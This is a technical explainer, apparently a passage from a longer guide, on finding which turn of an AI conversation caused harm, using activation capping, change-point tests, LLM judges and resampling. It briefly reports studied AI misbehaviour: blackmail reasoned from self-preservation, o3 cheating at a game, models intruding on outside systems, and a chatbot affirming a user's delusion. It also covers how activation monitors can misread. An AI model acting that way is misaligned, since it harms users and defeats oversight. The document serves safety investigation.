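Here v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the lowest value allowed. If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise, h stays the same. The researchers applied this cap to eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. It cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts with instructions to adopt a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

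The researchers also replayed several harmful conversations in which a person or a model had played the user. In one, the user came to believe they were uncovering a theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With its activations capped, it hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a drift curve, because the researchers intervened on the activations and the behaviour changed. But the cap applied to every reply, so the replay does not show which turn mattered. The user's later messages were also kept the same, so they responded to replies the capped model never gave.

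### When a direction changes its meaning

A projection is useful only if the direction means the same thing late in a conversation as it did at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed that this meaning can change. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions, then asked more questions after ready-made conversations. In one of these, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, answers about basic science stayed roughly where they had been along the direction, but answers about the conversation's subject swapped sides. A monitor that relied on this direction would have classified false claims about that subject as true.

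The effect was much weaker when the model had written a story. In a script where two models argued over whether they were conscious, the answers switched sides with each speaker. Lampinen and colleagues tested directions for truth and ethics in a few conversations and did not test the Assistant Axis. But the axis also comes from short exchanges, so anyone applying it to a long transcript should check that known examples still fall on the correct side late in the conversation.

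The same doubt applies to displays that show activations to users. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes one built for Llama 3.1 8B that tracks six traits, including empathy and sycophancy. At each turn, it reads the activations at the end of the user's message, before the model replies, and adds a dot to a panel. In a randomised study, 246 people chatted with the model for ten minutes and then rated its traits. Participants with a display gave ratings closer to the activation scores than those without one, a modest standardised difference of 0.36. Ratings were somewhat closer with a display that updated every turn than with one that showed only the starting scores.

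This comparison treats the activation scores as correct, and the people who did better had been shown them. One participant ignored the display and found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", although its empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's error, but the replies did read as supportive, so the score may have been wrong.

After each message, the display also highlights the trait that has moved most. Some trait has always moved most, so users see a "behavioral swing" even when the change is only noise.

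### Finding the change point

A simple change-point test asks whether two flat levels fit the curve better than one, and where the break between them falls. In the invented example, the scores 1, 3, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have an average of 6, and their squared distances from it add up to 52. The investigator tries every possible break, takes a separate average on each side, and adds up the squared distances again:

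| Second level starts at | Average before | Average from there on | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| **A3** | **2** | **8** | **4** |
| A4 | 3.7 | 8.3 | 19.3 |
| A5 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 33.3 |
| A6 | 5.4 | 9 | 41.2 |

The best break is at A3. Some break always fits best, so the investigator also has to check how often chance would produce one this good. Of the 720 possible orders of the six scores, 96 (13%) have a break that fits at least as well, so six replies are too few to rule out chance. If each score occurred twice in a row, making 12 replies, the figure would be 0.4%.

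Shuffling treats the turns as independent, but each reply depends on earlier ones, so the test will find too many changes. It also can't distinguish a switch from gradual drift, because two levels fit a steadily rising curve better than one does. To tell them apart, the investigator can compare the step with a straight line. Here the line leaves a sum of 7.2 and the step leaves 4, which is too small a difference to decide between them with only six points. Testing many curves also produces more false alarms, and with 28 labels and a 5% threshold, one or two would show a change by chance.

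Published experiments do not settle which pattern is typical. The curves in *Drift No More?* stay within a band, but the rewriting task lasted only eight turns. A small exploratory experiment with Llama 3.1 70B found sudden switches instead. The model had to follow an instruction, such as never using contractions, in each of 26 long dialogues. It broke the instruction in 21 of them, and in 20 of those the break was sharp. The sharp breaks came most often around turn 10, just after the rewriting task would have ended.

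That result is a reason to run longer tests, but little more, because it comes from one model and the experimenter recorded activations only at every fifth turn. A rule that a single contraction can break will also seem to fail suddenly, even if the model had been getting steadily closer to breaking it. The bounded result deserves more weight because it covers several models and two kinds of task, but it supports only the claim that divergence need not grow with every turn. Neither experiment involved people who came to harm.

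### Why a change point does not name a cause

Several events could have caused the jump at A3. The user may have asked just before it whether the theory would change history. The compliment in A2 may have led to a stronger one. The software may have dropped the sober explanation in A1 to save space, or the company may have switched to a new version of the model. The model may have picked an unlikely word by chance. Any of these would give the same six scores. Plotting the user's enthusiasm on the same chart would not identify the cause, because a rise just before A3 could have caused the jump or been another effect of A2.

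The curve also measures endorsement, not the chance of the letter. In this example both rise most at A3, so the change point happens to be the pivotal turn. The two would be different turns if a reply gave the user the address of the authorities but was no warmer than the last one. The curve does not show the point of commitment, so the investigator still has to find it by resampling.

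## Asking a language model to name the turn

A drift curve shows when a score moved, but finding out why still requires reading the turns. An investigator can give that job to a judge, a language model that reads the transcript, names a turn and explains its choice. Researchers call this automated failure attribution. They have tested it mostly on AI agents that failed tasks with a checkable answer. In those tests, a step is one message or action by an agent.

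An investigator has to tell the judge whether to look for the onset turn, the pivotal turn, the point of commitment or a repair point. Most of the tests below use labels like those of Who&When, which mark the earliest repair point. A good score on these tests doesn't show that a judge can find the pivotal turn or the point of commitment.

### Reading whole, step by step or by halves

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistaken step in a transcript. In the simplest, the model reads the whole transcript and names the step. In the step-by-step version, it receives one more step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In the binary search, it selects the half of the transcript that it judges to contain the mistake, then receives only that half and repeats until one step is left.

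| Procedure | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, long runs | Tokens used, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 13.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 20.4% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Search by halves | 20.3% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | – |

The short runs had at most ten steps and came from automatically assembled teams of agents, while the long ones had up to 130 steps and came from one hand-built system. Each accuracy is an average over two conditions, one where the judge was given the right answer to the task and one where it wasn't. Step-by-step reading averaged about 14% over both kinds of run, the best result but only slightly better than guessing. In the longest runs, all three procedures scored close to zero.

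Reading everything at once was better for finding the approximate location of the error. On the long runs, this method came within five steps of the label 43% of the time, against 34% for step-by-step reading. It also identified the responsible agent in more than half of the runs.

Step-by-step reading has a different weakness. A judge that stops at the first error it notices will often stop at a harmless one, and a longer run gives it more chances to do so. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or 7.6 per run, but only one per run was the decisive error that caused the failure. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the others.

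A search by halves assumes that the trouble starts at one point and never goes away afterwards. This holds when programmers use the same search to find the change that broke a program, because every version before that change works and every later one is broken. It doesn't hold for a conversation in which the model recovers and relapses. Suppose a chatbot calls a theory revolutionary at message 100, withdraws the claim at message 200 and repeats it at message 700. A judge that finds the conversation sound at message 500 will search the second half and miss the first claim, even if the relapse grew out of it. The assumption also fails when the conversation drifts gradually, since each half contains part of the change.

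The search also can't recover from a wrong choice. A log of 20,000 messages takes up to 15 choices, and if each is right 90% of the time, all 15 will be right only 21% of the time. Results vary widely in practice. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search by halves with the open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 59.9% on one collection of failed runs and 2.7% on the short Who&When runs.

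### Rereading and testing each candidate

A judge that has settled on a plausible answer may leave much of a long log unread. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) let judges open parts of a log as needed and then answer. They then told each judge three times to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not examined. In a control condition, they only asked it to reconsider.

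On 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, this instruction raised the F1 score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.471 to 0.608, while the request to reconsider raised it only to 0.479. F1 combines false alarms and misses into a number from 0 to 1. Either instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.356 to 0.569. These scores measure whether the judge named the right kind of cause, not the right step. On a set of 33 runs where the judge had to mark the faulty passage, each model found only two more passages than before.

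Rereading made results worse on the short Who&When runs, where GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437. The judge had already seen nearly everything, and Raj and colleagues think the repeated prompts merely pressured it into changing its answer. A majority vote over four independent readings did not help either, and on one set of long runs it lowered Opus 4.8's score from 0.482 to 0.430.

*TRAJDEBUG* makes the judge test each suspected error before choosing one. The judge has to quote both the mistaken statement and the text it contradicts, then check whether a later step corrected the mistake and whether the mistake affected the result. It picks from the candidates that remain. With the same underlying model, this method raised average step accuracy over seven sets of runs from 25.7% to 34.1%. On coding runs of about 120 steps, it found 21 of 86 decisive errors instead of 15. Requiring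 two quotations would also suit a chat transcript. In the invented conversation, the judge could quote "revolutionary" from A3 alongside the sober explanation in A1.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, test candidates in conversations where the assistant has misunderstood what the user wants. Their method, Loci, treats each exchange as an update that rules out some of the things the user might want. After the user rejects a proposal, it gives update *i* the score

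c_i = Σ_x b(x) × (1 − ℓ_i(x))

b(x) is the probability that the user wants x, given the conversation and the rejection, and ℓ_i(x) is 1 if update *i* allows x and 0 if it rules x out. An update scores high if it excludes things the user probably wants. Suppose an assistant has recorded that the user wants a certain departure time, a direct flight and a price under some limit, and the user rejects its suggestion. Six other flights violate only the time requirement, two violate only the direct-flight requirement, and one violates only the price limit. If exactly one recorded requirement is wrong, and the flights and requirements are otherwise equally plausible, the probability that the time is wrong is 6/9, or 67%.

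In failed conversations with planted errors, Loci ranked a wrong update first 74.4% of the time at the highest error rate tested, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. But Loci needs a complete list of what the user might want, and no such list exists for a conversation that reinforced a delusion.

### What newer models achieve

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested twelve models on Who&When in October 2026. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on the short runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39.3% on the long hand-made ones (Claude Opus 4.8). These scores are far above the 2025 results, and even stronger models have come out since, but the test sets were small. The percentages imply 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the top scores correspond to 33 and 11 correct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 led on the long runs by one transcript,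 and the 95% confidence interval for its score is about 24% to 58%.

Zheng and colleagues then asked whether a model's activations contain more information about the faulty step than its answer does. They studied seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations at the last token of each step and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate labelled faulty steps from the rest. On a new run, the probe picks the step with the highest score. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the best of three prompts found it in 14.3%. On the long runs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%.

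The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled runs and the prompted model did not. It may also have learned partly where faulty steps usually fall, and the study gives no score for a classifier that sees only position. The second experiment, which the researchers call grafting, is better evidence because it changes the model's answer. It uses attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier tokens. The researchers identified one group of heads that attended most to the faulty step in the training runs, and another group that contributed most to the step number in the model's answer. On a new run, the first group selects a step by vote, and the graft adds a signal to the second group that makes the model more likely to answer with that step's number.

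Grafting raised Qwen 7B from 14.3% to 30.2% on the short runs and beat the best prompt on all seven models. The models therefore contained some information about the faulty step that was missing from their answers. Choosing the heads still required labelled runs, and the experiments do not show whether large models also contain information that their answers leave out. GPT-5.6 Terra, with an ordinary prompt, scored higher on the short runs than any of the probes.

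### Models trained to find the step

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate attribution model on such activations. It passes each run through an unchanged language model and averages the activations over each step. It keeps the layers that best separate faulty steps from others, and calculates how far each step lies from the average step in successful runs. A smaller network then learns to rank the faulty step first, using 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. On Who&When, *ReCast* beat the strongest alternative by 5.7 percentage points on the short runs and 9.2 on the long ones.

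Step labels are expensive, so Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues train without them. Their method, SOAP, needs only a collection of runs known to have failed, plus some labelled runs for tuning. It scores a step as suspicious if its activations fit poorly with selected patterns in that collection. The difficulty is that the most suspicious step is often a consequence of the error. In one run, an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover, and those attempts looked worse than the click. SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion back:

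new score of step i = S_i + γ × B_i

S_i is step *i*'s own score, B_i is the average score of later steps, weighted by their attention to step *i*, and γ sets the strength of the correction. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of the short runs and 34.5% of the long ones.

To apply either method to a harmful conversation, we would need a collection of comparable conversations. ReCast would also need an agreed faulty turn in each failed conversation. Both methods learn what is unusual or typical in failed tasks, which may have little to do with how a chatbot reinforces a delusion.

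### When the last step is usually right

A high score means little if a rule that never reads the transcript scores just as well. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested such rules on agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. In three sets of failed runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and none of the methods they tested on these sets did better.

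This is because of how the failures were labeled. Most of these agents had given up without taking a harmful action, so no step had made success impossible. By convention, the label went to the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. In a larger collection, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures with a confirmed step, the positional rules did little better than chance.

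The convention also made some judges look less accurate than they were. Mistral-Small-24B matched 41% of the labels in one set, but 85% after the researchers told it to name the point where the agent gave up. The same problem would arise when the complaint about a harmful conversation is an omission, such as the AI never discouraging self-harm. An investigator could label either the first missed opportunity or the last, and a judge can match that label reliably only if the investigator tells it which one to name.

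Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best positional rule, such as always naming the last step, from every reported score. This correction matters less on other collections. In another set of airline failures, naming the last step was right only 15% of the time. On Who&When, the best positional rule scores 16% on the short runs (name the first step) and 12% on the long ones (name the last). The newer models' scores of 52% and 39% are well above that, so these models must be using information in the text.

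### Four tests of a benchmark

A judge can also pick the right step from a clue in the text without checking that step against the rest of the run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, propose four tests for this and apply them to benchmarks with injected errors. Researchers cause these errors on purpose so that they know where each one is, whereas agents produce natural failures unaided.

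Input restriction gives a simple predictor only part of the transcript. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, injected each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. Xu and Gao trained a word-frequency classifier to judge each step from the agent's reasoning at that step alone. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1 read the full runs of the first system and found the faulty step in 59% of them. Some injected errors may be obvious to any careful reader, as in one run where the agent was asked to find a cellphone and reasons that a CD will do instead. Even so, a high score on a benchmark that a one-step classifier can solve does not show that a judge compared steps.

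The first system had another clue, because its record contained no reasoning after the injected error. Choosing the last step with reasoning was therefore right in 310 of the 311 runs. Cue following tests whether a judge relies on such a clue by moving the clue while leaving the error in place. Xu and Gao did this by filling the empty fields after the error with plausible reasoning. The judges they had trained on the benchmark's labels had scored almost 100% before the change, and lost between 31 and 99 percentage points after it. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, used as zero-shot judges (without that training), lost 4 and 9 points. The one-step classifier also lost 9, even though its input didn't show where the reasoning stopped, so the extra text alone explains little of the trained judges' drop.

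Residual accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the runs that the simple predictor gets wrong. On the AFTraj benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that sees only the words of the current turn each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 of these were the same. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 errors that the classifier missed, a residual accuracy of 57%, so it was doing something the classifier could not.

Aggregation asks whether a ranking survives a different mix of failures or a different metric. Two thirds of the AFTraj failures were injected, and separating them from the natural ones breaks the tie:

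| Method | Injected errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All (163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B activations | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The two trained methods did much worse on natural failures than on injected ones, while GPT-4.1 did slightly better. Part of the difference may come from the type of task, because all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural ones came from other agent tasks. The gaps were smaller within those other tasks, and the sample was too small to confirm them. The choice of metric can also mislead. On a third benchmark, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When an answer had to name exactly the right agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5%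 and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

The column for natural failures is the relevant one for an investigator, because nobody planted the error in a real conversation. The results also support using a general model with a clear prompt rather than one trained on injected errors, unless the trained model has passed the same tests on natural failures.

### Judges on harmful conversations

None of the accuracies above was measured on harmful conversations. The evidence from such conversations is mostly about labelling messages, which is a different task from naming a turn. If a judge named the turn where praise became grandiose, we would have no reliable label to check its answer against, because the annotators in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* barely agreed on that label.

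Harm can also be spread over several turns. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) simulated users who pursued a harmful aim either in one message or over several turns. All three assistants tested gave more harmful responses when the aim was spread out. This suggests that a judge scoring messages separately could miss the build-up, though it doesn't show whether a judge can locate the turn responsible.

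In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined the automatic checks on a chatbot their employer made, which takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the checks had reported two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. Problems visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic, were easier to catch than problems that depended on several messages. One customer asked about the price of a coffee, then about caffeine, and then said "just confirm my order". A reader has to go back three turns to see whether the chatbot confirmed the right order.

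The judge had often recorded such problems, writing 114 notes about faulty confirmations or shopping carts across 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three categories, and it filed 113 of those notes under "brand voice". The software that raised the alarm did not use the categories. The samples are small and come from one product, but the remedy is simple. Anyone who asks a judge to review a harmful conversation should include a category for contradictions between turns and read the judge's free-text notes as well as its scores.

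An investigator could measure a judge's accuracy by planting a harmful reply in a long, otherwise sound conversation. *RankJudge* (2026) does something similar with ordinary conversations about reference material. It tells the judge that the worse of two conversations contains exactly one problematic reply, and asks for the round in which it occurs. A real conversation may contain no harmful reply or several, so the test should include both kinds. The investigator should also run a classifier that reads one turn at a time. If it finds the planted reply as often as the judge does, the test shows only that the reply was easy to spot without the rest of the conversation.

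## Regenerating the conversation from each turn

A judge that names A3 can only infer what would have happened without it. Resampling tests this by experiment.

The method needs the original model but no access to its internals. Researchers have mostly tried it on mathematics problems, simulated decision processes and AI agents. The few experiments on harmful chats regenerated one reply or a handful of turns.

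### Estimating the chance at each turn

For an assistant turn *k*, the procedure is:

1. Restore the prefix of turn *k*, including any system prompt, memory and tool results.
2. Have the same model write a new turn *k* with its original settings.
3. Continue the conversation to a fixed length, with a user simulator writing the person's messages (whether it behaves like the real person is a separate problem).
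4. Score the ending 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 *n* times. The share of endings with the outcome is p(k).

One continuation per turn is not enough. *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents* (October 2026) describes branches of agent tasks that the researchers reran five times each with a different model as the user. The results correlated at only 0.63 to 0.68 with the original single runs.

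Even with many continuations, p(k) is an estimate and needs an interval. The Wilson interval suits shares close to 0 or 100%:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of continuations, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose a tester runs 100 continuations from each reply in the invented conversation and counts the letters to the authorities:

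| Redrawn from | Continuations with the letter | 95% interval | Rise when the recorded reply stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 20% | 13–29% | 5 points |
| A2 | 25% | 18–34% | 15 points |
| **A3** | **40%** | **31–50%** | **45 points** |
| A4 | 85% | 77–91% | 10 points |
| A5 | 95% | 89–98% | 2 points |
| A6 | 97% | 92–99% | 3 points |
| Recorded run | 100% | – | – |

The row for A4 gives the chance of the letter when A1 to A3 are kept and the model regenerates everything from A4 on. A reply's rise is the chance of the letter when that reply is kept minus the chance when the model regenerates it. For A3, this is 85 − 40 = 45 points. The six rises add up to 80 points, the gap between the 20% chance at the start and 100%, because the letter appeared in the original conversation.

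A3 is therefore the pivotal turn. Its rise has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so its lead over A2 is probably not due to chance. The 5 points for A1 could easily be noise.

The figure for A3 also includes the effect of the user's recorded reply to it, because the continuations from A4 keep that reply. To separate the two effects, the tester can start another 100 continuations right after A3 and let the simulator write the reply.

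### Finding the point of commitment

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) compares each p(k) with the recorded run rather than with the next turn. Measured this way, redrawing A1 lowers the chance of the letter by 80 points, A2 by 75, A3 by 60, A4 by 15, A5 by 5 and A6 by 3. Most of the 80 points for A1 come from redrawing the later replies, including A3, so A1 having the largest drop does not show that its sober explanation mattered most.

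Shah deals with this confound by choosing the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. That step is meant to be the last point where a new decision could still rescue the run. Shah tested the rule on a simulated three-step process whose middle step decided the outcome. The rule picked the middle step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect.

The rule works less well on the invented conversation. The Wilson interval for 97 letters in 100 continuations runs from 92 to 99%. It excludes 100%, so the rule picks A6, where an escape is very unlikely. Even a single escape would make the interval exclude 100%. With more continuations, the rule will tend to pick even later turns.

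The type of interval also matters. Shah uses a bootstrap interval for the difference from the recorded run, which means repeatedly drawing 100 results, with replacement, from the original 100. For A6, about 5% of these draws would contain no escape. A simple 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so it would include zero, and the rule would pick A5.

Setting a minimum effect gives a more useful answer. If redrawing a turn has to lower the chance of the letter by at least ten points, the point of commitment is A4, because redrawing A4 lowers it by 15 points and redrawing A5 by only 5. A minimum of 20 points would move the point of commitment to A3. The tester should choose the minimum before seeing the results and run enough continuations to tell whether an effect meets it. With 100 continuations, the interval for A4's effect is 9 to 23 points, so the effect could be slightly below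 even the ten-point minimum.

Resampling can miss a repair point, because the same model may never write the better reply. To test a specific reply, the tester has to edit the turn, as Li and colleagues do.

### When the new reply repeats the old one

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled the sentences a model writes while reasoning about a problem. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25 and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers ran 100 continuations from each sentence until the model had settled on an answer.

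In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It was on course to answer 20, which is wrong, until sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal first. The chance of the correct answer, 19, then jumped. Some earlier studies used a test that needs less computation, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately. That test missed the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation when it was interrupted. Similarly, asking the chatbot after A3 whether it would write to the authorities is no substitute for letting the conversation continue.

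Bogdan and colleagues also found that when a redrawn sentence means the same as the original, the comparison reveals little about whether the original mattered. They therefore converted the sentences to embeddings and kept only the redraws whose similarity to the original was below the median for their data. They call the resulting measure counterfactual importance.

In the invented conversation, suppose 40 of the 100 new versions of A3 again call the theory revolutionary, and 34 of those 40 conversations end with the letter. Of the 60 that don't call it revolutionary, 6 end with the letter. Together these give the 40% in the table. But the chance of the letter is 85% when A3 calls the theory revolutionary and 10% when it doesn't, a difference of 75 points rather than 45.

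Both numbers are useful. The 45 points measure how much worse the recorded reply was than the model's typical reply at that moment. The 75 points measure how much the claim itself mattered. If earlier turns had made the claim almost certain, so that the model repeated it in 95 of 100 redraws, the rise would have been only about 4 points, even though the claim mattered just as much. The tester would also have only five conversations without the claim, too few for a useful estimate of its effect.

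An idea removed from one turn can also return in a later one. The new A3 might call the theory merely interesting, and A4 might then call it revolutionary. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) handles this by regenerating repeatedly until the idea doesn't return. The number of attempts this takes is called the idea's resilience. The paper measures the outcome only in continuations where the idea never returns.

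They tried this on four models in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant learns that a manager plans to replace it and is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, usually within four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect. All types of sentence had looked about equally important when measured by ordinary counterfactual importance.

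The stricter measure can exaggerate, however, because continuations in which an idea never returns may also differ in other ways. In a chat, for example, the simulated user may have changed the subject in those continuations, and that may have prevented the letter. An investigator should therefore report the ordinary rise as well.

### From sentences to whole transcripts

In January 2026, Gerson and Aditya applied the method to whole agent runs, treating each action and its result as one step. This suits commercial models, because their providers often don't let outsiders restart a reply partway through. The agents played noughts and crosses against an opponent they could not beat fairly. They could either cheat or give up points for a hint.

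The researchers took four runs by OpenAI's o3 and sampled 20 continuations from before and after each action. In the runs that ended in cheating, the pivotal action was an early attempt to read the opponent's program. The attempt failed and gave o3 no information, but it still made cheating more likely. In the runs that ended with a hint, the pivotal action was going straight to the practice game. Twenty continuations give only a rough estimate of the cheating rate (if half end in cheating, the 95% interval is 30 to 70%), so it matters that the pattern held in all four runs.

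GPT-5 showed no such pattern. In one run, its tendency to take the hint grew gradually, and the actions with the largest effects were ordinary, such as starting the practice game. In its cheating runs, the changes were abrupt, but Gerson and Aditya could not tell whether these reflected a general cause or a few rare samples.

Macar and colleagues found gradual change in another setting. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose cases where it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied more and more of the model's reasoning into a prompt without the hint, drawing 100 continuations each time. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. If the rate of harmful continuations rises the same way in a conversation, the tester should report the rate at every turn.

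In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used resampling to investigate real incidents in which several of its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. One model attacked systems it believed were part of the exercise, then recognised a real company and stopped. When the investigators regenerated the run repeatedly from that moment, the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. Nobody could have learned from the transcript alone that the recorded ending was lucky.

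The ten-action limit affects that figure. Anthropic points out that if each decision to continue is fairly independent of the last, a model with even a small chance of stopping each time will probably stop eventually, but if the decisions are strongly linked, it may never stop. Each p(k) therefore applies only to a stated continuation length.

Evidence from harmful chats is more limited. Moore and colleagues drew only one new reply per prefix and never continued the conversation from it, so their results don't give p(k) for any turn.

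*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) comes closer to a full replay, although with a simulated user. It continued 270 conversations from a recorded first reply for three more exchanges. When the first reply had broken one of the benchmark's requirements for chatbot behaviour, the violation rate was about 68% at each later turn. This doesn't show that the first reply caused the later violations, because the model might have broken the requirement anyway. To test that, the study would also have needed conversations that started from regenerated first replies.

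### Two turns that cause harm together

The rises in the table come from adding the turns in the order they happened, which affects how credit is divided when two turns cause harm only in combination. Suppose a harm occurs only if two replies are both bad, and each is bad again with probability 0.3 when the model redraws it, independently of the other.

If the tester redraws both replies, the chance of harm is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Keeping only the earlier bad reply raises it to 0.3, and keeping both raises it to 1. The earlier reply therefore gets credit for 0.21 and the later one for 0.70, although their roles are identical. Testing each reply while keeping the other one bad gives them equal credit of 0.70, but the total of 1.40 is more than the 0.91 that the two replies together add to the chance of harm.

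The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over every order in which the tester could add the replies. With two replies, each comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets:

½ × [ (0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3) ] = 0.455

The two values add up to 0.91, as they should. Shah tested an estimator of this kind on a simulated process with the same structure plus a third, irrelevant step. The estimator assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two important steps and about 0 to the third, for a total of 0.909.

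The calculation is harder to apply to real conversations than to Shah's simulated steps, which had no wording that needed to fit together. It requires the tester to keep a later reply while regenerating an earlier one. For example, A4 assures the user that they are not deluded. If the new A2 and A3 are sober and the user never asks about delusion, the recorded A4 makes no sense, and the model has to respond to a conversation that would never have happened.

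The number of combinations also doubles with each reply, so 6 replies give 64 combinations and 200 give more than 10^60. Shah therefore estimates the values from a random sample of orders. In a long chat, testing two or three turns that an annotator or judge already suspects would be more practical, since three turns give only eight combinations.

### The cost of a long conversation

Resampling every turn takes a lot of compute, because each continuation has to regenerate the rest of the conversation. In a conversation with 200 replies, a continuation from the first reply requires 200 new replies, one from the second requires 199, and so on. One continuation from every reply requires 200 × 201 / 2 = 20,100 new replies. Fifty continuations from every reply require about one million, plus roughly as many simulated user messages.

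The number of new replies needed grows with the square of the conversation's length. A log of 20,000 messages has about 10,000 replies, and regenerating the conversation from each one would require 2.5 billion new replies. Gerson and Aditya spent about $3,000 on their whole two-week project, but their games were short and they resampled only a few runs.

A coarse-to-fine search takes far fewer new replies. In the conversation with 200 replies, the tester could start with every 25th reply, which takes 45,000 new replies at 50 continuations each. If the largest rise is between replies 101 and 126, the tester next tries every fifth reply in that stretch, then every reply in the group of five with the largest rise. If that group is between replies 111 and 116, these two rounds take 17,500 new replies each. The total is 80,000, or 8% of the number needed to test every reply.

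The search can miss a turn whose effect is cancelled by a later one. If a reply raises the chance of harm by 40 points and a warning ten replies later lowers it by 40, the coarse round shows no change. The tester can reduce this risk by also testing any turns that annotators or a judge have flagged. *Thought Branches* also suggests choosing which positions to resample most, but does not test a method for doing so.

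Noise can also produce an apparent rise. If the true chance stayed at 50% throughout, running 50 continuations from each of 200 replies would still typically show at least one rise of more than 25 points. The tester should therefore run new continuations from before and after the chosen turn, and use only those to report the size of the rise.

Another way to reduce the work is to generate only one reply per draw. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that redraws only an agent's next decision, because a full rerun takes a lot of work and may diverge for unrelated reasons. In a chat, this would show how often the model calls the theory revolutionary at A3, but not whether the letter follows.

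A developer with many similar conversations can run fewer continuations from each turn and average the results across conversations. In a study of how a model screens job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of an application and ran only one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the effect of each group. Averaging can show that a type of reply tends to cause harm, but not which turn mattered in a particular conversation.

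### Errors in scoring the endings

If the outcome is broader than the letter, the tester needs a judge to score the endings. If the judge misses a share *m* of bad endings and wrongly flags a share *f* of good ones, the tester will on average observe:

observed share = f + (1 − m − f) × true share

With both error rates at 10%, the 40% at A3 becomes 42% and the 85% at A4 becomes 78%. The rise for A3 shrinks from 45 points to 36, but A3 still stands out.

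The point of commitment is easier to get wrong, because it depends on small differences from 100%. A judge that misses 3% of bad endings would report a rate of 97% even if every continuation from A6 ended badly, and Shah's rule would count those errors as escapes. Shah prefers outcomes that a fixed rule can check. Anthropic likewise trusts comparisons between conditions more than a single rate from one judge.

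Comparisons are safer only if the judge makes the same errors on both sides. A judge that reads the whole transcript may mark later replies as harmful more readily when A3 is present, because of the praise in it. If the regenerated part is enough to score the outcome, the tester can show the judge only that part. The tester can also have people check some endings from each side without knowing which side they came from.

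### Whether the replay matches the original

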